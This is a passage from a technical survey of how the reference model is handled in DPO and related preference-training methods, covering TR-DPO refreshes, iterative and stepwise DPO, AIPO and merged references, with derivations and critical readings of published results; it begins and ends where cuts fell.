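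The proof that the methods differ when the condition fails relies on the DPO loss falling when the policy's gap widens slightly. This step works only if all labels for the pair agree, and then a wider gap also lowers the loss for correctly ranked pairs. Yang and colleagues themselves acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the optimal policy favours.

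The condition therefore identifies the pairs for which the KL-penalized objective itself favours the rejected response; it does not mark where the two methods begin to disagree. RLHF with the same reference and penalty has this problem too. Whether it counts as a failure depends on what the reference is for, since the penalty is meant to preserve the reference's behaviour unless the reward is high enough to justify changing it.

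Yang and colleagues find that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reference gaps have a standard deviation of 47 nats, while the reward differences contribute only 0.2 nats on average. That contribution implies an average reward difference of 0.02, at which annotators would agree on a pair just 50.5% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators agreed three to one, the reward differences would contribute 11 nats, and about 37% of pairs would still violate the condition, assuming the gaps are roughly normally distributed.

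They also tested what happens with a worse reference. They fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data and then ran DPO on the remaining pairs, with the damaged model as both starting point and reference. DPO reached length-controlled win rates of only 15% to 17%. Their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization, reached 24% to 28% from the same damaged models. It subtracts a margin from βΔ inside the sigmoid, so that a pair needs a larger Δ before its gradient fades:

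$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

This margin is unusable as written for whole responses, because a log-probability of −40 makes one of the fractions about 2 × 10¹⁷. The probabilities were presumably rescaled in the experiments. The results still show that a different loss can correct much of the error that DPO leaves when it starts from a bad reference.

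With an undamaged reference, Yang and colleagues' method had a smaller advantage over DPO, at 26.6% against 25.1%. They also tried setting negative reference gaps to zero, the central idea of Hybrid-DPO. Under a newer judge model, this scored 23.9% and their own method scored 34.0%. They report no score for DPO on the undamaged reference with that judge, so we can't tell whether ignoring the reference when it misranks a pair improved on DPO in their setting.

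## Replacing the reference during a training run

DPO also works with a reference that changes during training. Gorbatovski and colleagues keep the loss the same and periodically replace the reference with the current policy. They call this TR-DPO, after trust-region optimization, which searches within a limited distance of the current point and then moves that region. They introduced it to counter the flattening of the loss on separated pairs. The policy can end up further from the SFT model, which they consider harmless as long as the answers keep improving.

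### Hard and soft refresh

TR-DPO begins like ordinary DPO, with the policy and the reference both equal to the SFT model. A hard refresh then copies the policy's weights into the reference every τ steps. (This τ is a number of steps, unrelated to the tolerance in Kruzhilov's stopping model.) A soft refresh instead blends the two sets of weights after every step:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

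Blending the policy's weights into the reference with coefficient α gives ordinary DPO when α = 0 and a hard refresh at every step when α = 1. The blend works because both networks started from the same weights, whereas blending two unrelated networks would produce nonsense.

The same procedure works with other losses that contain a reference. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried it with IPO, which pulls each pair's margin towards a fixed target, and with KTO, which learns from responses individually labelled good or bad. They call these versions TR-IPO and TR-KTO.

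Suppose the SFT model favours the rejected response by 20 nats and the policy now favours the chosen one by 30. The margin is 50 nats, and at β = 0.1 the gradient factor βσ(−βΔ) has fallen to 0.00067. A hard refresh leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged, but the reference now also favours the chosen response by 30 nats, so the margin is zero and the factor returns to β/2, or 0.05, which is 75 times as large. The policy must then favour the chosen response by 80 nats before the pair is equally saturated again.

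For a misranked pair at a margin of −50 nats, the refresh cuts the gradient factor from 0.099 to 0.05, because the margin no longer includes how much worse the policy had made this pair. In the earlier batch with 5% misranked pairs, their share of the total gradient factor falls from 89% to 5%, while the total grows ninefold. A refresh therefore mostly increases the weight of pairs that the policy has already separated.

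The optimizer determines how much of this jump reaches the weights. Gorbatovski and colleagues used Adam with a decay rate of 0.95 for the running average of squared gradients. If every gradient suddenly became nine times as large and stayed that large, this average would adapt quickly enough to keep the steps from growing by more than about 11%. With a decay rate of 0.999, the default in Hugging Face's trainer, the average adapts more slowly, and the steps would be five times their normal size about 20 steps after the refresh, unless gradient clipping limited them.

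### What repeated refreshes add up to

The formula for the optimal policy shows how far repeated refreshes could take a model. What follows is a calculation, not an experimental result. Suppose that training solves each stage exactly before the next refresh, and that the reward $r$ stays the same throughout. The first stage turns the SFT model $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0 \exp(r/\beta)$. The refresh makes $\pi_1$ the reference, so the second stage ends at

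$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1 \exp(r/\beta) \;\propto\; \pi_0 \exp(2r/\beta).$$

After $K$ stages, each followed by a refresh, the new reference is

$$\pi_K(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{K\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is also the optimal policy for a single stage with beta divided by $K$. For example, ten stages at β = 0.1 have the same optimal policy as one stage at β = 0.01.

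For a pair on which three out of four annotators agree, each stage adds 11 nats to the margin at β = 0.1, so four stages add 44. A single stage would reach that margin only if 81 out of 82 annotators agreed. The margin keeps growing because each refresh counts the same data again as if they were new evidence.

As $K$ grows, the effective penalty weight β/K approaches zero, and the policy concentrates on the response with the highest reward. Its KL divergence from the SFT model approaches the negative log-probability of that response under the SFT model, which is 40 nats if the log-probability is −40. Each stage still penalizes divergence from the latest reference, but no stage directly penalizes the total divergence from the SFT model.

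Soft refresh is at the opposite extreme, because the reference moves long before training has solved anything. Suppose that the policy's weights move by the same amount $v$ at every step, and let $L$ be the distance by which the reference trails the policy just after blending. The next step increases the distance to $L + v$, and blending then leaves a fraction 1 − α of it. In a steady state,

$$L = (1-\alpha)(L+v), \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,v.$$

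At α = 0.6, the reference is two-thirds of a step behind the policy. If a 500-step run separates a pair by 50 nats, an average step adds 0.1 nats, so the margin in the loss stays near 0.07 nats. At β = 0.05, the sigmoid weight then stays near 0.499. The loss is practically linear in the margin, with a slope of −β/2, so pairs never saturate, and the policy stops moving only because the learning rate decays and the run ends. Kruzhilov found training less stable with a linear loss than at any positive beta, so one might expect soft refresh to cause trouble too.

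### The toy decision problem

Gorbatovski and colleagues first tested refreshes on a problem with nine possible action sequences. They trained a recurrent network with three hidden units to imitate three of the sequences, then trained it for 200 epochs on a single preference pair from two of those three. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

In the toy problem, DPO and IPO without refreshes moved some of the probability to the seven sequences outside the pair. With refreshes (α = 0.6 or τ = 8), those sequences lost probability and the chosen sequence gained it. KTO raised the chosen sequence's probability with or without refreshes, so there was nothing for refreshes to correct.

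The gradient formula suggests that the refreshes in this experiment only moved the network further along the path it was already on. With only one pair, the reference affects the size of the gradient but not its direction, so under gradient descent with small steps the network follows the same path with or without refreshes. A longer run or a higher learning rate should have the same effect as a refresh. The experiment shows that stopping early can leave probability on off-data sequences that further training would recover, but not that refreshes lead to a better path. With many pairs, refreshes can change the path because they change how much each pair contributes to the gradient.

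### Pythia models and a very late refresh

The next experiments used Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, trained on the HH-RLHF conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each refreshed model with its ordinary counterpart on 500 test prompts. The table gives the percentages of prompts on which the refreshed model won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Method and model size | Conversations, soft (α = 0.6) | Conversations, hard (τ = 512) | Summaries, soft (α = 0.6) | Summaries, hard (τ = 512) |
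|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-DPO 2.8B | 42.4 / 32.4 | 39.8 / 36.8 | 46.4 / 41.8 | 47.4 / 42.0 |
| TR-DPO 6.9B | 35.0 / 40.6 | 39.6 / 37.4 | 40.0 / 47.8 | 49.4 / 41.0 |
| TR-DPO 12B | 40.0 / 36.0 | 39.4 / 34.2 | 43.8 / 45.0 | 42.0 / 45.6 |
| TR-IPO 2.8B | 43.2 / 34.4 | 45.4 / 32.2 | 43.2 / 45.4 | 45.8 / 44.6 |
| TR-IPO 6.9B | 39.0 / 37.8 | 41.0 / 38.8 | 39.2 / 48.2 | 52.5 / 38.2 |
| TR-IPO 12B | 34.2 / 35.8 | 36.0 / 36.4 | 39.4 / 48.4 | 47.4 / 38.2 |
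| TR-KTO 2.8B | 37.4 / 34.4 | 40.4 / 33.6 | 46.2 / 42.2 | 45.0 / 38.6 |
| TR-KTO 6.9B | 36.6 / 37.0 | 35.8 / 37.8 | 47.0 / 40.2 | 50.8 / 35.8 |
| TR-KTO 12B | 37.6 / 34.2 | 40.8 / 32.0 | 41.8 / 41.6 | 50.8 / 34.2 |

Hard refresh did better in 15 of 18 comparisons and soft refresh in only 10. With 500 prompts, the gap between wins and losses has to be about 8 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Seven of the hard-refresh gains are at least that large, while soft refresh has two gains and two losses of that size.

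For the 2.8B model, Gorbatovski and colleagues report that both kinds of refresh beat DPO significantly on both datasets, with p-values just under 0.05 on the summaries. They used Fisher's exact test, and their p-values match a test that treats wins and losses as two separate samples of 500. But a win for one model is a loss for the other. A sign test, which compares wins with losses directly, gives p-values of about 0.2 for the summaries. On the conversations, it gives about 0.01 for soft refresh and 0.06 for hard refresh. (Their significance table has 41.8% wins and 34.2% losses for the latter, a wider gap than in the main results above.)

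At τ = 512, the number of reference refreshes depends on the length of the run. The batch size was 128 and each run made one pass through the data. The conversation dataset has 160,800 pairs, which gives 1,256 steps and two refreshes. The summary dataset has 73,396 pairs, which gives 573 steps and one refresh, 61 steps before the end.

By then the learning rate had almost decayed to zero. With the published schedule, the steps after the refresh account for 1.4% of the run's summed learning rates. Yet five of the seven large gains from hard refresh are on this dataset, including TR-IPO's lead of 14 points and TR-KTO's leads of 15 and 17. So little training seems unlikely to have produced them. Either the runs were longer than the published settings imply, or the models differed for some other reason, such as the random seed. The missing result for τ = 1,024 on this dataset suggests that the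 runs were shorter than 1,024 steps.

### Llama 3 and the number of refreshes

The largest gains came from Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on UltraChat and then trained on UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback has 61,135 pairs, or 477 steps per pass, so τ = 512 would never have triggered a refresh of the reference model. The best interval for DPO and IPO was τ = 32. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for each interval.

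| τ | Refreshes during the run | TR-DPO | TR-IPO | TR-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refresh | 0 | 18.2% | 14.4% | 14.2% |
| 256 | 1 | 20.3% | 19.3% | 20.7% |
| 128 | 3 | 21.7% | 21.6% | 20.2% |
| 64 | 7 | 24.3% | 25.4% | 20.3% |
| 32 | 14 | 27.7% | 28.1% | 16.5% |
| 16 | 29 | 26.4% | 25.1% | 11.8% |

With soft refresh at α = 0.8, DPO scored a similar 27.3% and IPO scored 29.5%, its best result. KTO scored only 14.7% at that setting, but 20.7% at α = 0.6.

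Gorbatovski and colleagues copied the scores in the "no refresh" row from the paper that introduced SimPO, whose set-up they had replicated, rather than training those models themselves. Small differences in code or settings could therefore account for part of the gain. In the Hybrid-DPO experiment, plain DPO reached 24.3% on the same benchmark with a Llama 3 8B model, six points above the copied score. Gorbatovski and colleagues also chose α = 0.8 and τ = 32 using AlpacaEval 2 itself, which slightly favours the refreshed models.

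The other rows do not depend on the copied scores, and all of their runs used the same code. With 14 refreshes instead of one, the win rate was 7 points higher for TR-DPO and 9 points higher for TR-IPO. The standard errors are about 0.8 points, so this is good evidence that more frequent refreshes raised the win rate in this set-up, up to a point.

For DPO and IPO, the gains were smaller on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, where DPO scored 15.9% and the two TR-DPO versions scored 20.2% and 21.3%. DPO's and IPO's gains on AlpacaEval 2 also shrank when training started from Llama 3 Instruct, which had already gone through preference training. With this model, hard refresh raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 40.3% to 42.8% and IPO's from 35.6% to 42.6%, but left DPO's Arena-Hard score almost unchanged. KTO gained more from this starting point, rising from 33.1% to 41.3% on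 AlpacaEval 2.

GPT-4 judged all these comparisons, and a higher win rate did not mean greater knowledge. On MixEval, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tests, the Llama 3 Base models trained with DPO averaged 71.1% to 71.3% with or without refreshes. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, refreshes lowered DPO's score from 78.0% to 74.2% (soft) or 72.0% (hard), but raised IPO's from 64.0% to 82.7% (soft) or 71.5% (hard). All the models remained easy to jailbreak, with attacks succeeding at least 94% of the time.

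The results for soft refresh do not fit the lag calculation well. The reference is nine steps behind at α = 0.1 and a quarter of a step behind at α = 0.8. If an average step adds 0.1 nats to the margin and β is 0.05, the sigmoid weight is 0.489 at α = 0.1 and almost 0.5 at α = 0.8, so the two runs should produce very similar models. Yet TR-DPO scored 17.2% at α = 0.1 and 27.3% at α = 0.8, and scores rose fairly steadily in between. Either margins change much more from step to step than one would expect from the average, or the reference lagged further behind than the formula predicts.

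### Comparisons at the same KL divergence

If training reached the exact optimum at every stage, refreshing the reference would have the same effect as lowering beta. So a fair test compares a model trained with a refreshed reference to an ordinary DPO model that has moved equally far from the SFT model.

Gorbatovski and colleagues made this comparison with Pythia 2.8B on the HH-RLHF conversations. At several values of beta, they measured the KL divergence from the SFT model and had GPT-4 rate answers to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low divergence, the methods scored about the same. As divergence grew, the average ratings of ordinary DPO, IPO and KTO fell sooner, while the versions with refreshed references reached higher peaks.

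TR-DPO at β = 0.03 ended at the same KL divergence as DPO at β = 0.01, with better ratings. The formula for exactly solved stages predicts this match for hard refresh, because two refreshes divide the run into three stages and 0.03 divided by three is 0.01. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the last stage was short and had a low learning rate. Soft refresh at β = 0.03 also ended at the same KL divergence, although its reference moved at every step.

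The formula also predicts identical models, but the models differed. Both the chosen and the rejected responses had higher log-probabilities under TR-DPO than under DPO, so less probability had moved to responses outside the training data. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that limiting this shift matters more than lowering the probability of the rejected responses.

This is the best evidence that refreshing the reference does something that lowering beta does not. Answer length is also unlikely to explain the ratings, since TR-DPO models generally produced shorter answers than DPO models at a comparable KL divergence. The exception was soft refresh at β = 0.01, where the model repeated words. But the comparison covers only one small model and one dataset, and relies on GPT-4's ratings of 150 answers per model.

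### When refreshes are too frequent

Some settings made the model much worse. The table shows wins and losses against the ordinary methods for Pythia 2.8B on the conversations.

| Setting | TR-DPO | TR-IPO | TR-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 64 (19 refreshes) | 29.6 / 51.0 | 31.2 / 53.0 | 2.6 / 88.0 |
| τ = 128 (9 refreshes) | 39.8 / 40.0 | 46.8 / 35.2 | 30.8 / 50.2 |
| τ = 256 (4 refreshes) | 41.0 / 35.0 | 44.2 / 34.0 | 33.2 / 37.6 |
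| τ = 1,024 (1 refresh) | 42.8 / 34.6 | 43.4 / 35.8 | 11.8 / 79.0 |
| α = 0.8 | 39.2 / 41.6 | 34.2 / 47.8 | 6.0 / 86.0 |

On the summaries, TR-DPO at α = 0.8 lost 75% of comparisons and won 19%. With Llama 3, by contrast, α = 0.8 was the best setting for DPO and IPO, and even 29 refreshes improved on the copied DPO score. Llama 3 too became unstable at α = 0.9 or with an interval below 16 steps, and Gorbatovski and colleagues left those runs out of their tables. Neither the interval nor the number of refreshes carries over from one set-up to another.

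The lack of gradient saturation would explain why very frequent refreshes fail. Pairs that the policy has already separated, including mislabelled ones, keep producing full-strength gradients however large their margins grow.

But this does not explain all of TR-KTO's failures. At τ = 1,024, TR-KTO was identical to ordinary KTO until its single refresh, four-fifths of the way through the run, yet it lost 79% of comparisons with ordinary KTO. With two refreshes (τ = 512), it won 40.4% and lost 33.6%. It also lost more than 75% of comparisons at α = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but was roughly level at 0.4 and 0.5. This erratic pattern suggests that some TR-KTO runs failed for reasons other than the frequency of refreshes. Repeating the runs with other random seeds would help to settle this.

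### Keeping the moving reference within bounds

Replacing the reference has also been tested on image generators. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in many small steps, and its version of DPO uses the error in predicting the noise in place of a log-probability. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) applied hard refreshes to Stable Diffusion 1.5 every 32 training steps, in runs of 1,000 steps. The model lost the ability to produce plausible images. They suspect that the reference deteriorated along with the policy, until staying close to it no longer protected the model.

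They therefore limited how far the reference may move. Their method estimates the reference's divergence from the pretrained model by comparing the two models' noise-prediction errors on a few preferred images. Once the divergence exceeds a threshold, the reference stays frozen for the rest of the run. The policy can still move, but the reference no longer follows it, which prevents the unlimited loosening that the formula for repeated refreshes predicts.

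Kang and colleagues used five automatic scorers to compare images from each trained model with images from the untrained one. The average win rate was 69.4% with a fixed reference and 76.8% with the limited refreshes. It reached 78.8% when they also changed how much weight each denoising step gets in training. With the limit in place, refreshing every 32, 64 or 128 steps always beat the fixed reference.

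They also tried simpler ways of letting the model move further. Raising the learning rate fivefold made the model collapse, with a win rate of 24%. Cutting beta from 5,000 to 1,000 (beta values are much larger for image models) improved the average by at most 0.2 points, as did resetting the reference to the pretrained model whenever it crossed the threshold. They tried only one lower beta, but as in the matched comparison on Pythia, it did not achieve what a moving reference did.

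Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, use a reference that moves much more slowly. It is a running average of the policy's weights. Each step adds γ times the old reference weights to 1 − γ times the policy's weights, which is soft refresh with γ = 1 − α. Their loss differs from DPO's in how it weights each pair's gradient. The weight falls linearly as the margin grows, down to a small minimum, instead of following the sigmoid.

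Images scored highest with γ = 0.995, which by the lag formula puts the reference about 200 steps behind the policy. With γ = 0.99 or 0.9 (a lag of 99 or 9 steps), the results were worse than with a fixed reference. Gorbatovski and colleagues obtained their best results with a lag of less than one step, so the best lags in the two papers differ by a factor of several hundred. Differences in model type, loss, batch size and learning rate may all contribute, and they make it risky to copy a blending weight from one paper to another.

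### Refreshing at almost every step

Very frequent refreshes can also work for language models. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) replaces the reference every $k$ steps, often with $k = 1$. Unlike in TR-DPO, the training program computes the loss, copies the policy into the reference and only then updates the policy, so the reference used in the loss is always at least one step older than the policy.

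This difference has a large effect at $k$ = 1. If the copy comes after the update, as in TR-DPO, the policy and the reference are identical whenever the program computes the loss. All margins are zero, so every pair gets the same weight regardless of what the policy has learned. With the Humanline order, the loss measures the change made by the last step, so clipping can also have an effect. The program clips each token's probability ratio between policy and reference to a range from 0.22 to 4.48, and tokens outside this range do not contribute to the gradient.

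Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with DPO, KTO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On a fixed dataset, the Humanline changes made all three methods significantly better on AlpacaEval 2, and about as good as versions trained on fresh responses from the policy. Most of the improvement came from replacing the reference, but clipping was also needed to match those versions. Replacing the reference every four steps worked as well as replacing it every step, but copying the policy after the update instead of before it gave worse results.

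Training on mathematics required a longer interval. In GRPO runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, $k$ = 1 made the reward collapse, but intervals of 12 to 24 steps were stable. After 1,600 steps, the model trained with the Humanline changes solved 59.3% of the MATH500 problems. A model trained on fresh responses at every step achieved the same score, but its training required generating new responses 64 times as often.

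Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh motivate these changes with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people perceive gains, losses and probabilities. Their experiments support the training recipe but do not test that explanation. The recipe also requires users to retune the learning rate or the limit on gradient size, and GRPO on a fixed dataset takes about twice as long when the reference changes at every step. TR-DPO added less time in the UltraFeedback runs of Gorbatovski and colleagues, where hard refresh lengthened training by 3% to 4% and soft refresh by 4% to 7%.

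### Refresh options in training libraries

Hugging Face's DPO trainer can refresh the reference during training, but this option is off by default. If a user turns it on with `sync_ref_model` and keeps the default settings, the trainer moves the reference 60% of the way to the policy (α = 0.6) every 512 steps. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested two different methods, a hard refresh and a soft refresh. To use their hard refresh, a user has to set α to 1 and choose an interval. Their soft refresh requires an interval of 1.

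The default interval can also be longer than the run. With the batch size of 128 and the single pass through UltraFeedback used for Llama 3, training ends after 477 steps, so turning the option on would have no effect. Because the interval is measured in optimizer steps, changing the batch size also changes the number of refreshes per pass through the data.

Refreshing the reference during training rules out two common ways of saving memory. Ordinary DPO can compute all the reference log-probabilities before training and then discard the reference, but a reference that changes has to stay in memory. A LoRA run normally needs no separate copy of the reference, because switching off the added matrices recovers the original model, but it does need one if the reference is refreshed.

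Hugging Face's *BEMA for Reference Model* describes an experimental alternative that sets the reference to a corrected running average of the policy's weights. Once a user enables it, the reference updates every 400 steps by default. A plain average lags behind the policy, so the correction adds a fraction of the policy's total change since the start. With the default settings, this fraction is about 30% after 400 steps and then shrinks slowly.

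EasyDeL, another training library, has the same three options as the standard Hugging Face trainer, but by default it sets α to 0.9 and the interval to 64 steps. These settings are close to a hard refresh every 64 steps. That hard refresh improved on DPO's copied score for Llama 3 but lost to ordinary DPO by 51% to 30% for Pythia 2.8B.

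## Replacing the reference between rounds of new data

TR-DPO updates the reference while training on a fixed set of preference pairs. Many developers instead use iterative DPO, in which they train in rounds and collect new pairs for each one, usually from the latest model's responses. The newly trained model normally becomes the reference for the next round, so the data and the reference change together, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

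### One round of iterative DPO

A typical round has four steps:

1. The current model writes several responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. A person, a reward model or an automatic check compares the responses, and the training program pairs a better one with a worse one.
3. DPO trains the current model on these pairs, with a frozen copy of the current model as the reference.
4. The trained model becomes the current model, and the next round begins.

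In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) automate the whole loop. Their model also writes new prompts, and PairRM, a small reward model, picks the best and worst responses. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), the model writes 30 solutions to each problem using a Python interpreter, and each pair contains one solution that reached the right answer and one that did not.

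*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) uses the model from the previous round as the reference, but some earlier work on chat models kept the SFT model as the reference throughout, and the models still improved from round to round.

The formula for exactly solved stages shows what difference this makes on paper. Suppose the labels in round $k$ imply a reward $r_k$. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, then $K$ rounds end at

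$$\pi_K(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)+\dots+r_K(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the reference stays the SFT model $\pi_0$ and each round trains only on its own pairs, the exponent contains only $r_K/\beta$. An updated reference therefore keeps what the model learned in earlier rounds, including any mistakes.

### Stepwise DPO

Stepwise DPO (sDPO) also replaces the reference between stages but generates no new responses. *sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) splits existing preference data into parts and trains on one part at a time. The model trained on each part becomes both the starting point and the reference for the next.

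SOLAR 10.7B was trained first on about 12,000 OpenOrca pairs and then on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. OpenOrca came first because the initial model ranked more of its pairs correctly. The model averaged 74.31 on four benchmarks, compared with 72.67 for ordinary DPO on all the data at once. More than two-thirds of the gain came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA.

When Kim and colleagues split the same data at random, the average was 72.56, about the same as for ordinary DPO. They still replaced the reference between parts, so a new reference alone was not enough to improve the model, and the gain depended on the easy-to-hard order. They did not train on the ordered data with a fixed reference, so the order may help only in combination with a new reference.

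### Separating the new reference from the new data

*Building Math Agents* provides the most direct comparison in iterative DPO. Its method, multi-turn DPO (M-DPO), computes the loss only on tokens the model wrote, excluding the interpreter's output. The experiment trained Gemma 1.1 7B for three rounds, each on a different third of 60,000 prompts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder benchmark.

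| Reference | β | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Updated, after round 1 | 0.1 | 81.5 | 49.1 |
| Updated, after round 2 | 0.1 | 82.5 | 49.7 |
| Updated, after round 3 | 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Updated, final model | 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| Updated, final model | 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |
| Fixed, final model | 0.1 | 79.9 | 48.0 |

At β = 0.1, updating the reference raised scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH. The test sets have 1,319 and 5,000 problems, so the choice of problems can't explain gaps this large. However, the results come from a single model, possibly with only one run per setting.

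*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* suggests that updating the reference removes the overall KL constraint, which helps in mathematics because checking the final answer gives a fairly reliable reward. Two results do not fit this explanation well. Round 1 is the same in both set-ups, because both use the SFT model as the reference, yet the model with the fixed reference finished below its round 1 scores. A constraint should only have slowed its progress. Also, if every round were solved exactly with the same reward, three rounds at β = 0.5 with updated references would be equivalent to β = 0.17 with a fixed one. That is a tighter overall constraint than the fixed reference at β = 0.1, but the model with updated references still scored 2.9 and 1.7 points higher.

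The comparison does not hold the data fixed either. From round 2 on, each model trained on responses from its own line of models, so part of the gap may come from better data. The 2025 survey of DPO by Liu and colleagues reports that the updated reference gave better results but does not mention the difference in data.

Other experiments do even less to separate the effect of fresh responses from that of a fresh reference. Shen and colleagues divided a fixed number of pairs into more or fewer rounds. More rounds gave better and more stable results, up to a point. They suggest that both fresh responses and a fresh reference help, but they did not vary one without the other. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that accuracy rose from 73.1% after one round to 81.6% after four. It also tested whether more data alone explained the gain, by doubling the number of pairs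 in the first round, and concluded that updating the model mattered more. But updating the model changes the responses and the starting point as well as the reference.

*Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (2024) compares three references for Llama and Mistral models: the fixed SFT model, a periodic copy of the current policy, and a running average of the policy's weights. The running average did best, which suggests that the best reference may lie between the starting model and the latest one.

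### How errors carry over

Suppose a reward model is slightly biased towards length and prefers the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.5. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy after the first round favours the longer answer by 5 nats.

If this policy becomes the next reference, the margin returns to zero and the loss no longer penalizes those 5 nats. They remain even if the second round's labels are unbiased, because only labels that favour shorter answers would remove them. If the bias persists, the preference for longer answers grows to 15 nats after three rounds. If the SFT model were kept as the reference, the preference would stay at 5 nats under biased labels and disappear under unbiased ones.

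Random errors do less damage than systematic errors, which add up from round to round. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a pair on which 75% of annotators agreed will show 70% agreement. The optimal margin for the round falls from 11 to 8.5 nats but keeps the correct sign. With enough data, random errors therefore only slow learning.

Growing answer length is the best-known problem of this kind. Shen and colleagues found that Mistral 7B's answers averaged 2,198 characters after training on its own responses, compared with 1,623 after training on responses from other models. Both experiments ran for only one round with the same prompts and reward model, so the reference cannot explain the difference. Over several rounds, the answers grew even longer, until their length began to limit further improvement.

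Shen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the similarity of self-generated responses. The average similarity score between the chosen and rejected response was 0.86, compared with 0.64 for responses from other models. PairRM then has trouble telling which is better, and DPO pushes apart two responses that hardly differ. Their remedy gives the reference more influence. With δ for the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses, the loss becomes

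$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\delta_\theta-(1+\alpha)\,\delta_{\text{ref}}\,]\big), \qquad \alpha>0.$$

When the reference disagrees with the label, AIPO gives the pair less weight than DPO does. Hybrid-DPO ignores the reference in such cases, which gives the pair more weight than in DPO. AIPO's choice makes more sense when the labels are unreliable. It also curbs length, because longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities, so pairs with a longer chosen response tend to lose weight.

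The full AIPO loss adds a supervised term on the chosen response. Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with this loss reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2% on AlpacaEval 2. SPPO, another iterative method, had reached 38.8% with the same prompt source and reward model, and its answers were slightly longer. A possible drawback of AIPO is that the extra weight compounds when the reference is updated. At the optimum, each round multiplies the reference's gap by 1 + α, so with α = 0.1, ten rounds would multiply the SFT model's initial gap by 2.6.

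The loop can also run short of useful data. In the M-DPO experiment, the share of correct solutions rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last, while the solutions became less varied. On GSM8K, a β of 0.01 gave the best model after one round but the worst of the three updated models at the end, probably because its solutions lost variety fastest. On MATH, the final model with β = 0.01 still scored slightly higher than the one with β = 0.5. Taking a third of the solutions from the previous round's model raised the final scores from 83.1% to 83.9% on GSM8K and from 49.5% to 51.2% on MATH.

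*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct artificial traits, such as misanthropy, and then ran repeated cycles of DPO. The traits did not grow stronger when every cycle restarted from the initial model and used it as the reference. In that set-up, only the training data can carry a trait from one cycle to the next.

### Merging earlier checkpoints

Building the next reference from several earlier models can limit inherited errors. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, average the weights of the SFT model and the models from all rounds so far. They learn each model's share of the average by optimizing the merged model's preference for the chosen responses, with a bonus for more even shares.

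Llama 3.2 3B was trained for three rounds at β = 0.1, with some of the labels randomly flipped. GPT-4.1 nano compared its answers with the SFT model's, and the table gives the win rates in percent.

| Flipped labels | Latest model as reference: rounds 1, 2, 3 | Merged reference: rounds 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2, 62.0, 63.9 | 58.2, 66.1, 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8, 61.5, 59.7 | 56.8, 62.9, 68.4 |
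| 30% | 53.0, 55.4, 53.2 | 53.0, 57.4, 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6, 50.1, 49.0 | 50.6, 51.3, 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2, 46.7, 42.8 | 49.2, 48.5, 46.4 |

Fu and Xue conclude that noise accumulates when the latest model serves as the reference. With 10% of labels flipped, the win rate falls by only 1.8 points in the third round, which could be chance with 1,000 test prompts. The fall is clearer on prompts from another dataset, from 57.4% to 51.1%. The decline with 70% of labels flipped is less informative, because a model that learns from mostly reversed labels should get worse.

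In the third round, the merged reference was 6.9 points ahead with clean labels and 8.7 points ahead with 10% of labels flipped, so noise is also not the main reason for its advantage. The merged reference does more than hold the model back, since the model improved faster with it on clean labels.

The second round separates the effect of the reference from that of the data better than the M-DPO comparison does. Both methods have the same model after round 1 and use it to generate the responses for round 2. If both also continue training from that model, only the reference differs. The merged reference scored higher at all five noise levels, by 1.2 to 4.1 points. In this round it is a blend of the SFT model and the round 1 model, so a reference that lagged behind the policy did better than a fully updated one. The comparison does not include a fixed SFT reference.

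### Checks before accepting a new reference

In *ATLAS*, Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) replace the reference only if the new one passes two tests. Their method, EvoDPO, trains a small Llama model to write programs for tasks such as route planning. The system runs the programs and pairs higher-scoring ones with lower-scoring ones.

After each phase of training, the system picks the checkpoint with the best average score minus a penalty for divergence from the current reference. This candidate becomes the new reference if

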